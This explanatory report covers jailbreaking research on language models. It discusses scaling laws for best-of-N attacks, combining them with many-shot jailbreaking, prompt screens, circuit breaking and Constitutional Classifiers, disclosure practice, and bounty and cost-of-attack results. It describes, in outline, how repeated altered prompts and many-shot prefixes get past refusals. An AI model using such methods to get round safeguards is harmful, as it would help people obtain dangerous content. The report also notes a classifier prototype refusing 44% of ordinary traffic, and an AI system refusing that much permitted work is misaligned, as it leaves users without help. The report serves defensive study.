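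Biroli disputes both results. In Biroli's model, the success chances have a log-normal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve). This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, so the exponent keeps rising with more attempts. In tests with 400 harmful requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli also used results from up to 100 attempts to predict what share of requests would still not have succeeded after up to 10,000. On two AI models, the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for the method of Feng and colleagues.

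Biroli explains the switch to an exponential by the size of the test set. With 400 requests, the curve is a sum of 400 exponentials. Once the others have decayed, only the exponential for the hardest request remains. When Biroli cut the data into random subsets, the curves for smaller subsets departed from the prediction earlier, as they should if this explanation is right. This is convincing for Biroli's own data, but it doesn't show that Halder and colleagues were seeing the same effect, because Biroli did not repeat their experiment with optimised text.

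Biroli's evidence is limited to open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added numerical noise inside the model rather than changing the letters of the request. The graders also disagreed widely, with one flagging 4.4% of a set of answers as unsafe and another flagging 0.3% of the same answers. When people checked samples from one model, they agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. The predictions held up under both graders, but the exponents depend on which grader a researcher uses.

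Still, a rising exponent would explain why the earlier forecasts were too low. Hughes and colleagues underestimated the attack on the models where it worked best, and noticed that GPT-4o's curve bent slightly in the attacker's favour. Feng and colleagues' predictions for best-of-N on GPT-4.1 mini were also too low, by 3 and 6 percentage points. The choice of formula makes only a modest difference when forecasting over a tenfold increase in attempts, but it matters a lot over longer ranges. If Biroli is right, an attacker would need far fewer than 3 million attempts to reach a 95% success rate on Sonnet.

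### Combining best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also reduce the number of attempts needed by making each one more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then ran best-of-N on the whole input. The many-shot prompt alone worked on only 6.3% of requests. Together, the two attacks matched the success rate of best-of-N alone with less than a twentieth of the attempts.

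Testing defences against one attack at a time can understate a model's vulnerability. Many-shot jailbreaking had only a 6.3% success rate against Sonnet, but the many-shot prompt evidently weakened the model's refusals on many more requests, by too little to show up in a single attempt.

### Defences tested against best-of-N

The original paper tested two defences. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful. A Llama model trained this way gave harmful answers to 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. Cygnet, a product from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed measures, gave harmful answers to 67% after the team did some tuning of its own.

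Hughes said in the forum discussion that one defence, circuit breaking, changed the exponent "a bit" compared with Llama 3, whereas Anthropic's training against many-shot attacks had left it unchanged. The comparison with Llama 3 is shaky because Llama 3 8B's curve did not follow a power law, so it has no single exponent. Hughes also expected classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, but he had not yet tested this.

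Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, tested a screen that checks prompts before they reach the main model. A separate model judges several times whether the prompt is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak attempt. A "yes" counts twice as much as a "no", so the screen blocks the prompt if more than a third of the votes are "yes". The reasoning is that an altered request has to stay readable to get a useful answer, and if the main model can read it, the screening model can too.

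The screen blocked all 1,045 successful text prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published, and between 99.5% and 100% of the altered prompts in each of the other collections. A small model, Llama 3 8B, did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and detected 99.8% of the prompts that had jailbroken Llama 3 8B itself. Out of 250 ordinary prompts, Llama wrongly blocked one and Claude none, but 250 prompts are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms precisely. The repeated votes also add 5 calls to Claude or 25 to Llama for every request.

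Armstrong and colleagues expect the screen to make best-of-N about 500 times harder without changing the exponent. If one successful prompt in 500 gets past the screen, each attempt is 500 times less likely to succeed, so the attacker needs 500 times as many attempts to get the same result. On the rough line for Sonnet, 10,000 attempts would then achieve what 20 achieve without the screen, so the success rate would fall from 78% to about 25%.

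This assumes that the screen's mistakes are random. If the screen consistently misses certain requests, repeated attempts will succeed sooner on those. The Llama version let through 2 of the 159 requests in their original wording. The tests also used prompts that people had generated without the screen in place. A real attacker would keep altering a request until one version got past both the screen and the model, but Armstrong and colleagues did not run that attack.

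## How the attacks were disclosed, and what defenders did next

Anthropic shared the details of many-shot jailbreaking in confidence with academics and other AI companies, and put some mitigations in place on its own systems, before publishing on 2 April 2024. That December, Hughes and colleagues told other laboratories about best-of-N through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then released the paper. They also released their code, hoping it would help others measure the risk of misuse and design stronger defences.

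Both teams were following a custom from software security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the usual practice, in which the person who finds a flaw gives the company a few months to fix it and then publishes. But neither attack had a complete fix, so advance notice gave other companies time to prepare but no patch to install.

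### The arguments for and against publishing

Anil and colleagues said they published the attack to speed up a fix and to encourage developers and researchers to share exploits openly. They also published because they thought that someone else would soon discover it and that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks. Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* acknowledged that the disclosure might help malicious actors in the short term.

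Publishing the attacks brought outside help with defences. Meta and others developed defences against many-shot attacks, and Armstrong and colleagues tested theirs on best-of-N prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published. Nobody knows how many attackers used the same material, though. Publication also protects the users of some models much more than others, because some developers have been slow to use the defences. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a known public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That July, it tested four leading models with attacks that it assembled automatically from known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest, and that some of the successful attacks used parts from public forums and code repositories.

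The case for releasing code is weaker than for releasing a paper. Best-of-N is simple enough that a competent programmer could rebuild it from a description, so the code mainly saves work for less skilled people. However, researchers who compare defences need to run the same attack. Hughes and colleagues could have given the code only to researchers they had vetted, but fewer people would then have tested defences with it.

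Companies can also share exploits with each other without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement for its members to do this, but Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, want the members to publish how much they use it. Both men have tried to report jailbreaks from outside the big companies. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report them, and that both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction require non-disclosure agreements. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak (one that works on most harmful requests in a field), he received only an automated reply.

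Barton-Cooper and Gleave still oppose posting a powerful jailbreak before developers can fix it. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set waiting period has passed, but would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. By that standard, Hughes and colleagues published too much, since they released successful prompts as well as the method.

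The argument that others would have discovered these attacks independently is strong because both are so simple. Anthropic's later draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks is consistent with this argument, since it gives the top score for discoverability both to techniques that are already public and to those so easy to find that they might as well be. If many-shot jailbreaking was about to turn up elsewhere, publishing it added little danger. The papers' less obvious contribution was the power laws, which are more useful to a developer planning ahead than to an attacker, who can keep going until something works.

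### When the models became more dangerous

The judgement that models were not yet catastrophically dangerous was bound to become outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, and wrote in the announcement that such models had reached a threshold where they "present significant risks". Separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and redirect them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

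Anthropic's fourth reason can still justify its decision to publish in 2024, when a successful jailbreak did less damage and developers had time to respond. It could not justify publishing a new attack that worked on Fable 5 today. Perez's warnings in 2024 suggest he didn't think developers had long. A published method stays public as models improve, so the argument depended on developers using that time well.

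Reported jailbreaks now matter much more, as events after the launch showed. Within days, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its less guarded counterpart. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) linked the decision to a call from Amazon's chief executive, whose company had found a jailbreak, and to worries about Chinese access. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they concerned prompts for defensive security work, not mass exploitation.

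Anthropic later restored access with a new classifier, which it admits flags harmless coding requests more often. It also opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms, which let anyone submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic did much the same itself in 2024, but it has no equally open programme for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons.

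### From training refusals to screening conversations

By the end of 2024, developers had good reason not to rely on the model's own refusals. Anthropic's training against many-shot attacks had only delayed them, and adding a warning to the prompt had worked better. A separate classifier that screens only the main model's answers is also harder to mislead this way, because its input doesn't include the hundreds of examples that may lead the main model to comply.

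Anthropic built this idea into a full system in early 2025, with Perez as one of two lead advisers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one screen for what users send and another for what the model writes. Both learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals.

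The team had a language model without safety training write harmful and harmless questions and answers based on the constitution. They then translated and reworded these, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and generated new attacks automatically, building on Perez's 2022 work. To block a new kind of content, a company can change the constitution and generate new training data.

The output classifier updates its score with every token the model writes and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. It was trained to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. The input classifier also checks for attempts to make the model answer in code, because coded answers could get past a classifier that checks only the output.

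The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to find a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. They knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could try again after learning which of their answers had counted.

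They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful methods. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points without being especially useful.

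The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. The team then built a cheaper and more lenient version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the human attackers had not tested this version, so the best evidence of robustness still came from the prototype, which refused too much to be usable.

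Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human attackers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training cut this only to 14%, while an input classifier cut it to 2% and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The attackers had written these prompts to get around refusals, so the comparison probably understates how well safety training works against ordinary harmful requests.

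### A cheaper successor

The first classifiers judged questions and answers separately, so they could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which Perez also helped supervise, replaced them with one classifier that reads both together. The new classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the team looked for ways to use it less.

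They first put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. This first stage sends anything suspicious to the second for a closer look, so it can raise many false alarms without causing refusals. They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the main model already computes as it writes. In one example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needed about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than a small separate classifier.

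The probe was harder to train than to use because the team had labelled whole conversations as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. Many harmful conversations begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those openings as harmless. The team gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

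The final system combines the scores of the probe and a second-stage classifier. The team compared designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Running cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
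|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure in that column is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the protected model between tests. Anthropic's blog post describes an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design in this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the fall here is about a third.

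No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### How developers test safeguards now

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same design, with a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that does a second check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes several tests. In a public bounty programme, people made about 100,000 attempts to get a similarly protected Opus 4.8 to carry out cyberattack tasks. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. An automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with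 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Another tester tried 30 public jailbreaks with single harmful requests, and none worked. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak by launch, after only a few days of testing.

These are totals for a fixed amount of effort. Unlike the two 2024 papers, Anthropic's account of these tests does not show how the success rate changes with the number of attempts or the length of the prompt. The bounty programme was also a poor test of best-of-N, because the participants had no API access and couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale.

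The card does report the number of attempts for its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. That result doesn't show how the success rate changes with the number of attempts, and prompt injection is a different kind of attack from jailbreaking.

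Anthropic says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone can use them at scale. To measure the effort an attacker needs, FAR.AI researchers calculated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, they found one that worked in every field they tested for $58. They also jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. They found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. These estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort to adapt, and for some models expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.
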